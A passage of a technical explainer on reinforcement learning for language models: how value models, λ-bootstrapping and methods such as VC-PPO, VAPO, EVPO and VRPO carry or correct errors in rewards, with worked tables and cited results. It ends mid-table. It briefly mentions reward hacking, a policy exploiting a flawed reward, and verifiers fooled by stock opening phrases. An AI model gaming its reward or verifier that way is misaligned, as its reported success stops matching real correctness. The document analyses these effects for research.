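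This argument is the basis for Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, a simpler method that trains one value model on the preference data, freezes it, and uses it to guide the policy. The method needs no separate reward model or critic that learns alongside the policy. It reportedly uses 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time than existing methods. The argument also implies that if a reward model is wrong about what raters wanted, a value model trained on its scores has no further preference data with which to correct the mistake.

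The formal version of the argument is narrower. It proves that the two ways of estimating values give similar policy updates if both are accurate and the reward model is already close to the true reward, so it doesn't cover a reward model with large errors. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their value model may inherit biases from the preference data.

Two models trained on the same preferences can reach different conclusions, and one can be right where the other is wrong. In one comparison, a value model and an ordinary reward model both started from Llama 3 8B and trained on the same data. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the reward model scored higher on easy chat comparisons (95.5 to 88.3), but the value model scored higher on hard ones (67.5 to 58.5) and on reasoning (79.2 to 65.4). Without a trusted benchmark, nobody would have known which model to believe on the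 hard cases.

An ordinary critic, trained alongside the policy with PPO, scored 60.6 on held-out preference data, while the value model trained directly on preferences scored 68.1. On prompts from a different dataset, the critic scored 57.5 and the value model 63.3. Part of the gap may come from the test, because a PPO critic learns to predict rewards for the current policy's responses and the test contains responses from other models. Still, these results provide no evidence that a critic trained on a reward model's scores recovers preferences the reward model missed.

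### Knowledge from pretraining

A value model's predictions depend on its starting weights as well as on the rewards. Developers usually take those weights from a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. Huang, Wang and colleagues, for instance, started their value model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy.

A value model that starts from a pretrained network may already represent "24/2" and "12" as the same quantity. Suppose it has so far learned only from plain numerical answers, which the checker scores correctly. When the policy first writes "24/2", the value model may predict a high reward because the answer is right. If the checker then wrongly returns 0, the prediction is closer to the truth than the reward. This would be full correction, using information from pretraining.

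Further training tends to remove the value model's correction. Each time the reward rejects an answer written as a fraction, the value model's prediction has a large squared error, and the optimiser lowers the prediction. Pretraining can speed this up, because a network that already represents whether an answer is a fraction can easily learn that fractions get no reward, whereas a weaker network might not find the pattern. The correction is therefore likely to last longest where rejected cases are rare or the value model learns slowly. Updating the value model frequently, which Hou and colleagues found useful for long tasks, would make the correction disappear sooner.

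Pretrained knowledge can also contain the same mistake as the reward. Suppose a model answers a probability question many times, the majority answer becomes the reference, and most of the answers make the same common mistake. A value model that started from the same weights, or from another model trained on similar text, may initially predict a high reward for that wrong answer. Its prediction then agrees with the wrong label, so training on the label strengthens the mistake. The same can happen when raters share a popular misconception that also appears in the pretraining text.

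### Pooling across prompts

A value model uses the same weights for many prompts, so rewards on one prompt affect its predictions on others. Suppose the training set has 100 percentage questions, and the answer key is wrong for five of them, for reasons unrelated to their content. If the value model relies only on whether the arithmetic is right, it predicts 0.95 for right answers to all 100 questions.

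On the five bad questions, a right answer has an observed reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the prediction of 0.95 removes most of the error. On the other 95, the observed reward is exact and the prediction is off by 0.05. The average squared error for right answers falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. This gain disappears if the value model memorises the five bad questions, which is easier when training goes through the dataset several times.

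In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct an observed reward that is too high. Everitt and colleagues prove that reports about the reward from other states can correct this error. If at most $q$ states give false reports, a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ states gives the true reward, because the true reports outnumber the false ones. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough.

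Rewards on similar prompts can help a value model correct errors, provided that the errors are independent. A checker that rejects every fraction makes the same error on all 100 questions whose answers are fractions. Pooling those questions gives the value model 100 examples of correct answers that earn nothing, which strengthens its wrong estimate. Everitt and colleagues point out that even with reward reports from other states, an agent that assumes no limit on the corruption can't distinguish a world without errors from one with consistent errors everywhere.

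Pooling can also spread an error to cases that the checker scored correctly. Suppose the checker accepts a fraction only when the reference answer is a fraction, which happens on one question in ten. A value model that groups all correct fractions together predicts 0.1 for each of them, including the accepted ones, which correctly received a reward of 1.

### Fitting the truth before the errors

Another possibility is that a network learns the general rule behind the correct rewards before it learns the exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from image classification with wrong labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later in training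 it memorised the wrong labels.

They explain why with a simple linear classifier for two classes, in which some labels have been replaced at random but most are still correct. During training, each example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ and predicted probability $\hat p_i$ contributes

$$x_i(\hat p_i - y_i)$$

to the gradient. At the start, all predictions are near 0.5, so every example pulls with about the same strength. Because most labels are correct, the combined pull is toward the true rule. As the classifier improves, $\hat p_i - y_i$ shrinks toward 0 for the correctly labelled examples and grows toward 1 in size for the mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples then dominate the gradient. If the data have enough dimensions relative to the number of examples, the classifier eventually fits every wrong label.

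The gradient of a value model's squared error contains a similar factor, the prediction minus the observed reward, so a value model could learn in the same sequence. Researchers who study noisy labels already make use of this sequence. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the common assumption that examples with a consistently small training loss are probably labelled correctly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) notes that stopping training early may help for the same reason. Liu and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

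These results need care when applied to value models, because a classifier only has to rank the true class first. With 40% of labels flipped, a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.6 is still correct, but a value model that predicts 0.6 for an answer whose true reward is 1 has only learned the average observed reward. Success at classification may therefore show only what the flip-rate formula shows, that flipped labels can change the scale of predictions without changing their ranking.

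Networks don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones, either. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. At the start of training, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. The same happened with several optimisers and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, and they suggest that wrong labels then produce a stronger signal per example. Language-model training uses smaller batches, so it isn't clear how far the finding applies to it.

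Liu and Lu's other results support limiting a network's capacity. Networks too small to memorise everything often predicted the true answer even for the mislabelled examples, whereas larger ones fitted the wrong labels. But the larger networks had often also learned the rule. After training a network with 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest periodic component of each neuron's weights, and the stripped-down network was almost perfect on new examples.

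Extracting the rule this way required knowing the mathematical form of solutions to modular addition, and a method that didn't use that knowledge recovered less. A value model could likewise represent the correct answer internally while its output follows the wrong rewards, and only the output is used to compute the advantage.

Most of these experiments used random label errors, which are the hardest for a network to fit because they follow no pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared them with human annotators' mistakes on the same pictures. At the same overall error rate, networks memorised the human mistakes more easily. People tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures, so a network can predict their mistakes from visible features. Errors by checkers and raters are often predictable in a similar way.

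When a bias is simpler than the truth, a limited value model learns the bias first. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 to a response's reward if it is correct and 0.4 if it is long. Half of the responses are correct and half are long, independently of each other. Length is easy to detect, but judging correctness requires following the argument. Early in training, or with too little capacity, the value model may use length alone, and its best predictions would then be 0.7 for long responses and 0.3 for short ones.

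| Response | True reward | Observed reward | Value model using only length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Short and right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The observed reward is still higher for the right answer than for the wrong one, but the value model ranks the wrong one higher. Here the value model's limited capacity has made the error larger than it was in the reward.

Stock phrases could have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model verifiers accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that open with "Let's solve this problem step by step". A value model can predict a higher reward from that phrase before the response contains any mathematics. Stopping training early or shrinking the network would preserve this prediction and might remove the harder judgement about whether the answer is right. VRPO's information bottleneck restricts how much of the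 text's content reaches the value prediction, so it carries the same risk if the bias takes less information to represent than correctness does.

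## How the value model's estimate changes the policy update

A value model affects the policy only through the advantages. If pretraining or pooling across prompts makes its prediction for a response more accurate than the reward, the amount of correction that reaches the policy depends mostly on λ, and is zero on average at λ = 1.

### At λ = 1 the estimate cancels out

With γ and λ both set to 1 and a single reward $\tilde r$ at the end, the advantage of every token is $\tilde r - V(s_t)$. The value model therefore contributes $-V(s_t)\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ to the update at that token. Leaving out the minus sign, the average over the tokens the policy might choose is

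$$V(s_t)\sum_y \pi(y \mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid s_t)}{\pi(y \mid s_t)} = V(s_t)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid s_t) = V(s_t)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The proof does not depend on the value of $V(s_t)$, so the expected update is the gradient of the average observed reward whether the value model outputs the true chance of success, the checker's likely verdict, or a constant such as 7 at every token. Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on everything before the token.

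For example, we can treat each complete answer to the percentage question as a single choice. The policy writes "24/2" 40% of the time, "12" 40% and "14" 20%, and the checker accepts only "12". The policy computes these probabilities from scores called logits. The expected change in an answer's logit is the answer's probability times how far its reward is above or below the average reward.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Observed reward | Logit change under true reward | Logit change under observed reward |
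|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24/2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| 14 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

A value model that has learned the checker's behaviour predicts 0.4, the average observed reward, so the three advantages are −0.4, 0.6 and −0.4. If the value model has somehow learned the true rewards, it predicts 0.8, and the advantages are −0.8, 0.2 and −0.8. Both predictions produce the last column of the table, so the policy unlearns "24/2" at the same average rate.

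The truthful value model is the worse baseline here. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of how noisy the updates are, is 0.40 with its prediction of 0.8 and 0.24 with the prediction of 0.4. A baseline reduces noise by matching the rewards that training uses, including the wrong ones.

Shan and colleagues see the cancellation as a strength. They argue that value modelling resists reward hacking and tolerates imperfect models because value estimates leave the objective unchanged in expectation. This is true at λ = 1, in the sense that a bad value model gives the policy nothing new to exploit. For the same reason, even a good value model can't repair a reward that the policy is already exploiting.

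This also limits what more capable value models can do. Shan and colleagues built a generative critic, a language model that reasons in writing about an unfinished solution and rates its chance of success from 0 to 10. An ordinary value model produces its estimate in one pass through a network of fixed depth, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that some value functions are too hard to compute that way, however wide the network. They first train the critic to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then train it on the returns of actual responses. They also include the policy's size and recent average reward in the critic's prompt, because even GPT-5 predicts success poorly when it has little information about the model it is judging.

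On six mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained with the generative critic eventually overtook the one trained with an ordinary critic. But even if such a critic's estimate for an answer correctly reflects that 24/2 equals 12, that estimate does not affect the expected update at λ = 1.

### Constant flip rates only shorten the gradient

When a verifier flips verdicts at constant rates that add up to less than 1, the expected update already points the right way without any value model. The average observed reward for a response is $\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^*$, so the expected gradient is

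$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,\nabla \log \pi] = \rho_0\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\mathbb{E}[r^*\,\nabla \log \pi]$$

The term with $\rho_0$ alone vanishes for the same reason the baseline does. This leaves the gradient of the true reward, multiplied by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the gradient keeps its direction but is 0.7 times as long.

The shorter gradient matters less than it may seem, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's overall length. What matters is how the gradient compares with the sampling noise. Wei and colleagues give a useful approximation for this. If $B$ is the number of responses in a batch, the expected cosine between the batch's update and the gradient it should follow is about

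$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine for the average update, which has no sampling noise. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the update from one response divided by the squared length of the average update. Increasing the batch size $B$ shrinks $\nu/B$, but it can't raise the cosine above $c$.

Wei and colleagues compare updates with the gradient of the reward used in training. The formula works equally well with the gradient of the true reward, and using that gradient separates the two kinds of error. Flips at a constant rate leave $c$ at 1. If the policy is right half the time, they also leave the variance of the rewards almost unchanged, but the squared length of the average gradient falls to 0.49 of its original value. The noise scale therefore roughly doubles, and each batch needs about twice as many responses for the update to point as accurately. A value model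 can help by smoothing, which means reducing the variance.

For the checker that rejects "24/2", the cosine similarity between the last two columns of the table is only 0.33, and changing the batch size or the baseline can't raise it.

When averaging recovers the true reward most easily, the policy's average update is already in the right direction. A baseline can't correct the average direction if it is wrong, so any correction has to come from bootstrapping or a change to the algorithm.

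### Below λ = 1 the later predictions count

With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the generalized advantage estimate for a token that has $d$ more tokens after it is

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{d}\,\tilde r - V(s_t)$$

For a token $d$ tokens from the end of the response, the reward has weight $\lambda^d$ in the advantage, and the value model's later predictions have a total weight of $1-\lambda^d$. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight 100 tokens from the end is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so over most of a response the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

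Unlike $V(s_t)$, the later predictions depend on which token the policy chose, so they don't cancel. Suppose a correct response has five tokens and the checker wrongly gives it a reward of 0. Before each token, the value model predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 in turn, which is reasonable for a solution that is going well. The table shows the advantages at λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and the advantages at λ = 0.5 if the reward had been correct.

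| Token | Prediction before it | Weight of the reward at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1, reward 0 | λ = 0.5, reward 0 | λ = 0.5, reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.125 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

We calculate the λ = 0.5 column backward from the last token, whose advantage is the reward minus the prediction, 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The prediction doesn't change across the fourth token, so its advantage is half of the last token's, −0.4. The prediction rises by 0.1 across the third token, so its advantage is 0.1 plus half of −0.4, or −0.1. The same steps give 0.05 for the second token and 0.125 for the first.

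Bootstrapping has turned the first two advantages positive, close to what the correct reward would have given. This counts as correction under the definition used here, because the update now changes the probabilities of these tokens in the same direction as the true reward would. No prediction follows the last token, so its advantage is the reward minus the prediction before it at every λ. A more accurate value model makes this penalty larger. If the prediction before the last token had been 0.5, the penalty would have been −0.5 instead of −0.8.

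The arithmetic would be the same if the response were wrong, the checker were right and the value model were overconfident. Bootstrapping would then reinforce the opening of a bad solution. Lowering λ moves weight from the reward to the value model, which helps only where the value model is more accurate than the reward.

There is a neat formula for the best case, in which the value model gives the true chance of success everywhere. The average of its later predictions, over all the ways the response might continue, is then the true expected reward after the chosen token, $Q^*$. If the number of remaining tokens is fixed, the average advantage is

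$$(1-\lambda^{d})\,Q^* + \lambda^{d}\,\tilde Q - V(s_t)$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the expected observed reward. The policy follows a mixture of the two rewards, and the wrong one has weight $\lambda^d$. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end follows the true reward almost entirely. In the last 14 tokens, the observed reward has more than half the weight.

In mathematics, those last tokens usually contain the answer. If the answer key lists 14 when the correct answer is 12, a perfect value model could protect the reasoning that leads to 12, but the policy would still learn to write "14" after it. This mismatch could then damage the reasoning too, because the policy's final answer would no longer depend on it.

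At the other extreme, the value model has fully learned the observed reward. Its later predictions then average to $\tilde Q$, and the expected update follows the observed reward at every λ. This matches Schulman and colleagues' result that λ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate. "Accurate" here means accurate about the rewards used in training. Within this method, a value model can therefore correct the policy's direction only if its errors about the observed reward happen to bring its predictions closer to the true reward.

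### How VC-PPO and VAPO set λ

The best-known work on λ for long reasoning treats the rewards as correct and tries to stop errors in the value model from reaching the policy. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward. With ordinary PPO, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

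They traced this to the value model's starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones, so the value model's predictions rose simply because more of the response had been written. If predictions rise by 0.01 per token, then at λ = 0.95 a token far from the end gets about 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 of extra advantage, and tokens near the end get less. This error in the value model created a bias toward short answers, though the checker had no evident bias toward them.

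VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. Before the policy starts to learn, the value model trains on the returns of responses from the fixed starting policy. After that, the method uses λ = 1 for the value model's training targets and λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. If the targets also used λ = 0.95, the final reward would hardly affect the value predictions for early tokens.

In runs with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 41.9% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. When the researchers varied the policy's λ and kept the value model's at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Some bootstrapping (λ below 1) clearly helped in these runs, although the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is small and the test has few problems.

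Yuan and colleagues also claim to prove that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. The proof correctly removes $V(s_t)$, but its last line still contains the predictions for later states, and their errors don't cancel. The collapse they set out to explain is an example of such an error changing the direction of the policy update.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and let λ depend on the length of the response. Their formula is

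$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

where $l$ is the number of tokens and α = 0.05. This gives λ = 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In the longer response, the reward now has more than half the weight over roughly the last 350 tokens, instead of the last 14.

For long responses, the reward's weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. With α = 0.05 that is $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so even with this adjustment the update at the start of a response depends almost entirely on the value model. Wei and colleagues used the same formula with larger values of α. The next table gives the reward's weight at three places in a response of 10,000 tokens.

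| Setting | First token | Halfway | 100 tokens from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.006 |
| α = 0.05 (*VAPO*) | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.82 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.90 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full *VAPO* method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50 for DAPO (a refined version of GRPO) and 5 for ordinary PPO. The score fell to 45 without the length-dependent λ, to 33 without the separate λ for the value model, and to 11 without value pretraining. The method has four other components, such as a looser upper limit on how far a token's probability can rise, and removing any one lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

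At λ = 0.95, or with α = 0.05, the policy depends on the value model for nearly every token, so the value model has plenty of room to correct the reward. But with targets at λ = 1, training fits every prediction, including the one at the first token, directly to the observed reward. If the reward is systematically wrong, this pulls the value model toward the error at every position, and bootstrapping then passes the error on. Neither VC-PPO nor VAPO was tested with deliberately wrong rewards, so their gains don't show whether the value model would mostly correct such errors or pass them on.

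### Where the cancellation is only approximate

The proof for λ = 1 describes the average of a single, plain policy-gradient step. Real training differs from that step in several ways, which give the value estimate some influence even without bootstrapping.

PPO reuses each batch for several steps. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ preserves the cancellation as long as the current weights are independent of the sampled tokens, but after the first step the weights depend on those tokens. The cancellation can also fail if the trainer fits the value model to a batch before computing that batch's advantages, because $V(s_t)$ then contains information about what came after the token. Wei and colleagues avoid this in their control tasks by computing the advantages first.

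Clipping also breaks the cancellation because it removes some tokens' contributions and keeps others. A token with an advantage of −0.8 tends to reach the lower limit sooner than one with −0.1, so clipping cuts off more of its effect. At λ = 1, with rewards of 0 or 1 and predictions between them, the value model can't change the sign of an advantage. Bootstrapping allows it to turn a penalty into encouragement, as the first two tokens in the example showed, and PPO then applies the upper limit instead of the lower one.

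Many implementations normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a batch's mean is −0.6, a token with an advantage of −0.5 ends up positive. The subtraction shifts every token in the batch by the same amount, and the effect of that shift on the policy update nearly cancels on average, so the change of sign doesn't correct the error in the reward. The division rescales the whole batch by a factor that depends on the value model's errors.

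GRPO's group average has a small flaw of this kind, because it includes the response's own reward. Wei and colleagues show that this multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, so with a group of eight the gradient is an eighth shorter but points in the same direction. Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the direction, because it gives some prompts more weight than others. With rewards of 0 or 1 and at most 16 responses, the standard deviation of a group that contains both rewards is at least 0.24, which limits how much the weights can differ.

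All these effects can change the outcome of a run, but none systematically moves the policy toward the true reward. A baseline's largest practical effect is on the noise in the updates, because each update is computed from a finite batch and the course of the run depends on which samples are drawn.

### When a value model adds noise

Pan and colleagues work out where a value model stops reducing noise and starts adding it. They compare it with the simplest alternative, the average return of the batch, using explained variance:

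$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

Here $G$ is the observed return. Let $P_B$ be the variance of the correct values across unfinished responses, $P_A$ the variance of the value model's errors, and $R$ the average variance that remains in the return once the unfinished response is known. If the errors are unrelated to the remaining randomness, the formula becomes

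$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}$$

Explained variance is positive exactly when the value model's errors vary less than its target values. When it is zero or negative, the batch average is at least as good a baseline as the value model. The proof assumes γ = λ = 1.

Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO, computes explained variance for each group of responses and uses the value model only when the result is positive. On Sokoban, EVPO succeeded in 60.4% of attempts, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. On competition mathematics, EVPO scored 41.6%, PPO 37.3% and GRPO 37.9%, but the test set had only 32 problems, each attempted 16 times, and the scores are the best reached at any point in training. Pan and colleagues also tried switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best.

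Another experiment tested whether inaccurate value predictions cause worse performance. Researchers trained PPO on FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent crosses slippery ice, then added random noise to the value model's predictions as training continued. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, when typical values were about 0.5.

Random reward errors make it harder for a value model to be useful. Suppose half the unfinished responses have a true success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so that $P_B$ is 0.16 and $R$ is 0.09. A value model with an error variance of 0.1 has an explained variance of 0.24. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the correct predictions for the observed reward become 0.73 and 0.17, and $P_B$ falls to about 0.08. If the value model's error variance stays at 0.1, its explained variance drops to −0.09, and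 using it does more harm than good.

Explained variance measures agreement with the observed reward, so it can mislead when that reward has systematic errors. In the geometry problem whose checker rejects answers in degrees, suppose half the unfinished solutions use degrees and have a 90% chance of being right, while the other half use radians and have a 40% chance. A value model that predicts 0.9 and 0.4 matches the true chances, but its explained variance is about −1, so EVPO would switch it off. This is sensible for limiting noise, because using those predictions as the baseline makes these updates noisier. But a high explained variance is not evidence that a value model corrects reward errors, and a model with a low one may still predict correctness accurately.

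### Batch size and λ together

Larger batches reduce only the noise, so the best λ depends on how many responses each update uses. Wei and colleagues tested this by varying both, with the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO. For the mathematics runs, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 10,000 problems, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five benchmarks and three runs per setting. A smaller α means more bootstrapping.

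| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

With 4 responses per update, every version of PPO beats GRPO. With 1,024, heavily bootstrapped PPO is 2 points below GRPO, while the less bootstrapped versions are level with it. The trend was similar for agents working in a computer terminal, with one run per setting. At 128 attempts per update, PPO scored 33.8% with α = 0.5 and 32.0% with α = 1.5, against 29.1% for GRPO. At 2,048, all three were within 0.6 points of each other.

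Wei and colleagues checked the explanation on simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the correct gradient from about two million attempts. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, PPO's average update was always less accurate in direction than GRPO's, but it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, the direction became less accurate as training went on. PPO at λ = 1, which uses the value model only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO at α = 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size in both control environments.

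All these experiments treated the training reward as correct, so any departure from its gradient counted as an error. The 2-point gap at 1,024 responses shows that bootstrapping can change a language model's final performance even when there are enough samples to average out much of the noise. If the rewards are wrong, such a change could improve the model or harm it further, depending on whether the value model's estimates tend to differ from the observed reward in the direction of the true one.

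A better value model may matter little when bootstrapping is light. In the mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues gave the value model the reference answer and a worked solution, which the policy did not have. They also trained a value model without this information, at α = 1.5. By the last token of a response, the informed value model explained 97% of the variance in returns and the uninformed one 53%. The policies trained with the two value models differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems at every batch size from 16 to 4,096, and by at most 0.3 points on the average of the five benchmarks.

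## VRPO, a value model built to resist reward noise

Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University and the phone maker Honor argue that research on wrong rewards has focused on repairing reward models and filtering data, and has overlooked the value model. They say an ordinary value model fits the wrong rewards and passes the errors into the advantages. Their method, VRPO, adds two parts to the value model to prevent this. They claim that the modified value model can "correct noise rewards" and that it changes from a passive predictor into an active regulator of noise.

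"Noise" has a loose meaning here. In the experiments, the rewards come either from a frozen reward model or from comparison with a fixed reference answer, so all the errors are systematic bias by the definitions used so far. Correcting them would require rewards for other prompts or knowledge from pretraining.

### The information bottleneck

An ordinary value model computes its prediction directly from the network's last hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers. VRPO inserts a noisy channel between the two. For the unfinished response $x_t$, an encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of a new vector $z_t$, and the software draws that vector at random:

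$$z_t = \mu(x_t) + \sigma(x_t)\cdot\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A small network then predicts the return from $z_t$ alone. The loss for this part is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big[(V(z_t) - R_t)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t \mid x_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the return used as the training target and $\beta$ sets the price of information. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the sycophancy formula.) The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For one entry it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$.

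If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every text, the penalty is zero, but $z_t$ is pure noise. To separate promising responses from unpromising ones, it could use means of 1 and −1 with the same standard deviation. The penalty is then 0.5, and the two distributions still overlap a lot. With means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, they hardly overlap, but the penalty rises to about 2.3. The encoder therefore keeps a distinction only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\beta$ times the added penalty.

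Zhu and colleagues derive the loss from the objective $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z)$, where $I$ is mutual information, $X$ is the text, $Z$ is the compressed vector and $Y$ is the return. The first term rewards information in $Z$ that helps predict the return, and the second penalises any other information $Z$ keeps about the text.

This objective uses the observed return, so the bottleneck has no access to the true reward. If the checker rejects every fraction, then whether the answer is a fraction predicts the return very well and takes at most one bit to represent, so the loss favours keeping that information. The bottleneck should help more with wrong labels that follow no pattern, because the added randomness may blur the small differences between prompts that a network needs to memorise those labels.

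A bottleneck can also slow training without correcting anything. In the extreme case, the value model outputs the same number $c$ everywhere. The advantage of a token with $d$ more tokens after it is then $\lambda^d(\tilde r - c)$. With λ = 0.95, $c$ = 0.5 and a reward of 1, a token 50 places from the end gets an advantage of 0.04, whereas at λ = 1 it would get 0.5. The policy still learns from the wrong reward, but mostly in its last few tokens. VRPO's value model isn't constant, but a penalty that flattens its predictions has some of this effect whenever λ is below 1. (Implementations that rescale the advantages partly undo it.)

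### The entropy and perplexity losses

The second addition is a frozen language head, the output layer that turns a language model's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Training doesn't change the head itself, but two losses computed from its output change the network underneath:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = 0.5\sum_{t \in T_{\text{ent}}} H[P_V(\cdot \mid x_t)] \;+\; 0.5\sum_{t \in T_{\text{ppl}}} -\ln P_V(y_t \mid x_t)$$

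Here $P_V$ is the head's distribution and $H$ is its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, so minimising entropy makes the network more confident. The second term, which Zhu and colleagues call the perplexity loss, is small when the network gives a high probability to $y_t$, which appears to be the token that the policy wrote.

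The sets $T_{\text{ent}}$ and $T_{\text{ppl}}$ contain only tokens whose entropy or surprise exceeds a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 80% of tokens qualify. They leave out the rest on the grounds that language losses on every token add disturbance without much information.

Neither loss uses a correct answer. If the policy answers the percentage question with "14", the perplexity loss makes "14" more predictable, and the entropy loss favours confidence in whichever token is already most likely. More plausibly, the losses could help correct reward errors by keeping the hidden state close to a language model's, so that training on wrong rewards doesn't overwrite what the network learned in pretraining, such as that 24/2 equals 12. However, because the value model is trained by regression on the observed returns, it can also use this knowledge to predict the checker's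 mistakes.

The rest of VRPO is ordinary PPO with GAE. The value model's training target for each token is the token's advantage plus the current prediction. How much VRPO can correct the policy's direction therefore depends on λ, but neither the original nor the ACL 2026 version gives λ, γ or β. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight at the first token of a 95-token response, like those in the dialogue test, would be less than 1%.

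### Training on majority-vote answers

For the main mathematics test, Qwen3-8B answered 39,000 problems from the Light-R1 dataset five times each. Zhu and colleagues kept the 31,209 problems on which at least three answers agreed, and used the majority answer as the reference. For science, they started with 26,529 SuperGPQA questions and required only two matching answers, which left 10,075. Some of these reference answers are wrong, and a value model that starts from similar weights may well make the same mistakes.

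They tested the trained models on seven other benchmarks, four in mathematics and three in factual and scientific knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The columns without AIME24 (the 2024 edition of AIME) are recalculated from the individual scores. All the methods without a value model are related to GRPO or the simpler REINFORCE algorithm. The λ in λ-GRPO is unrelated to the λ in GAE.

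| Method | Value model | Qwen2.5-7B | Without AIME24 | Qwen3-8B | Without AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
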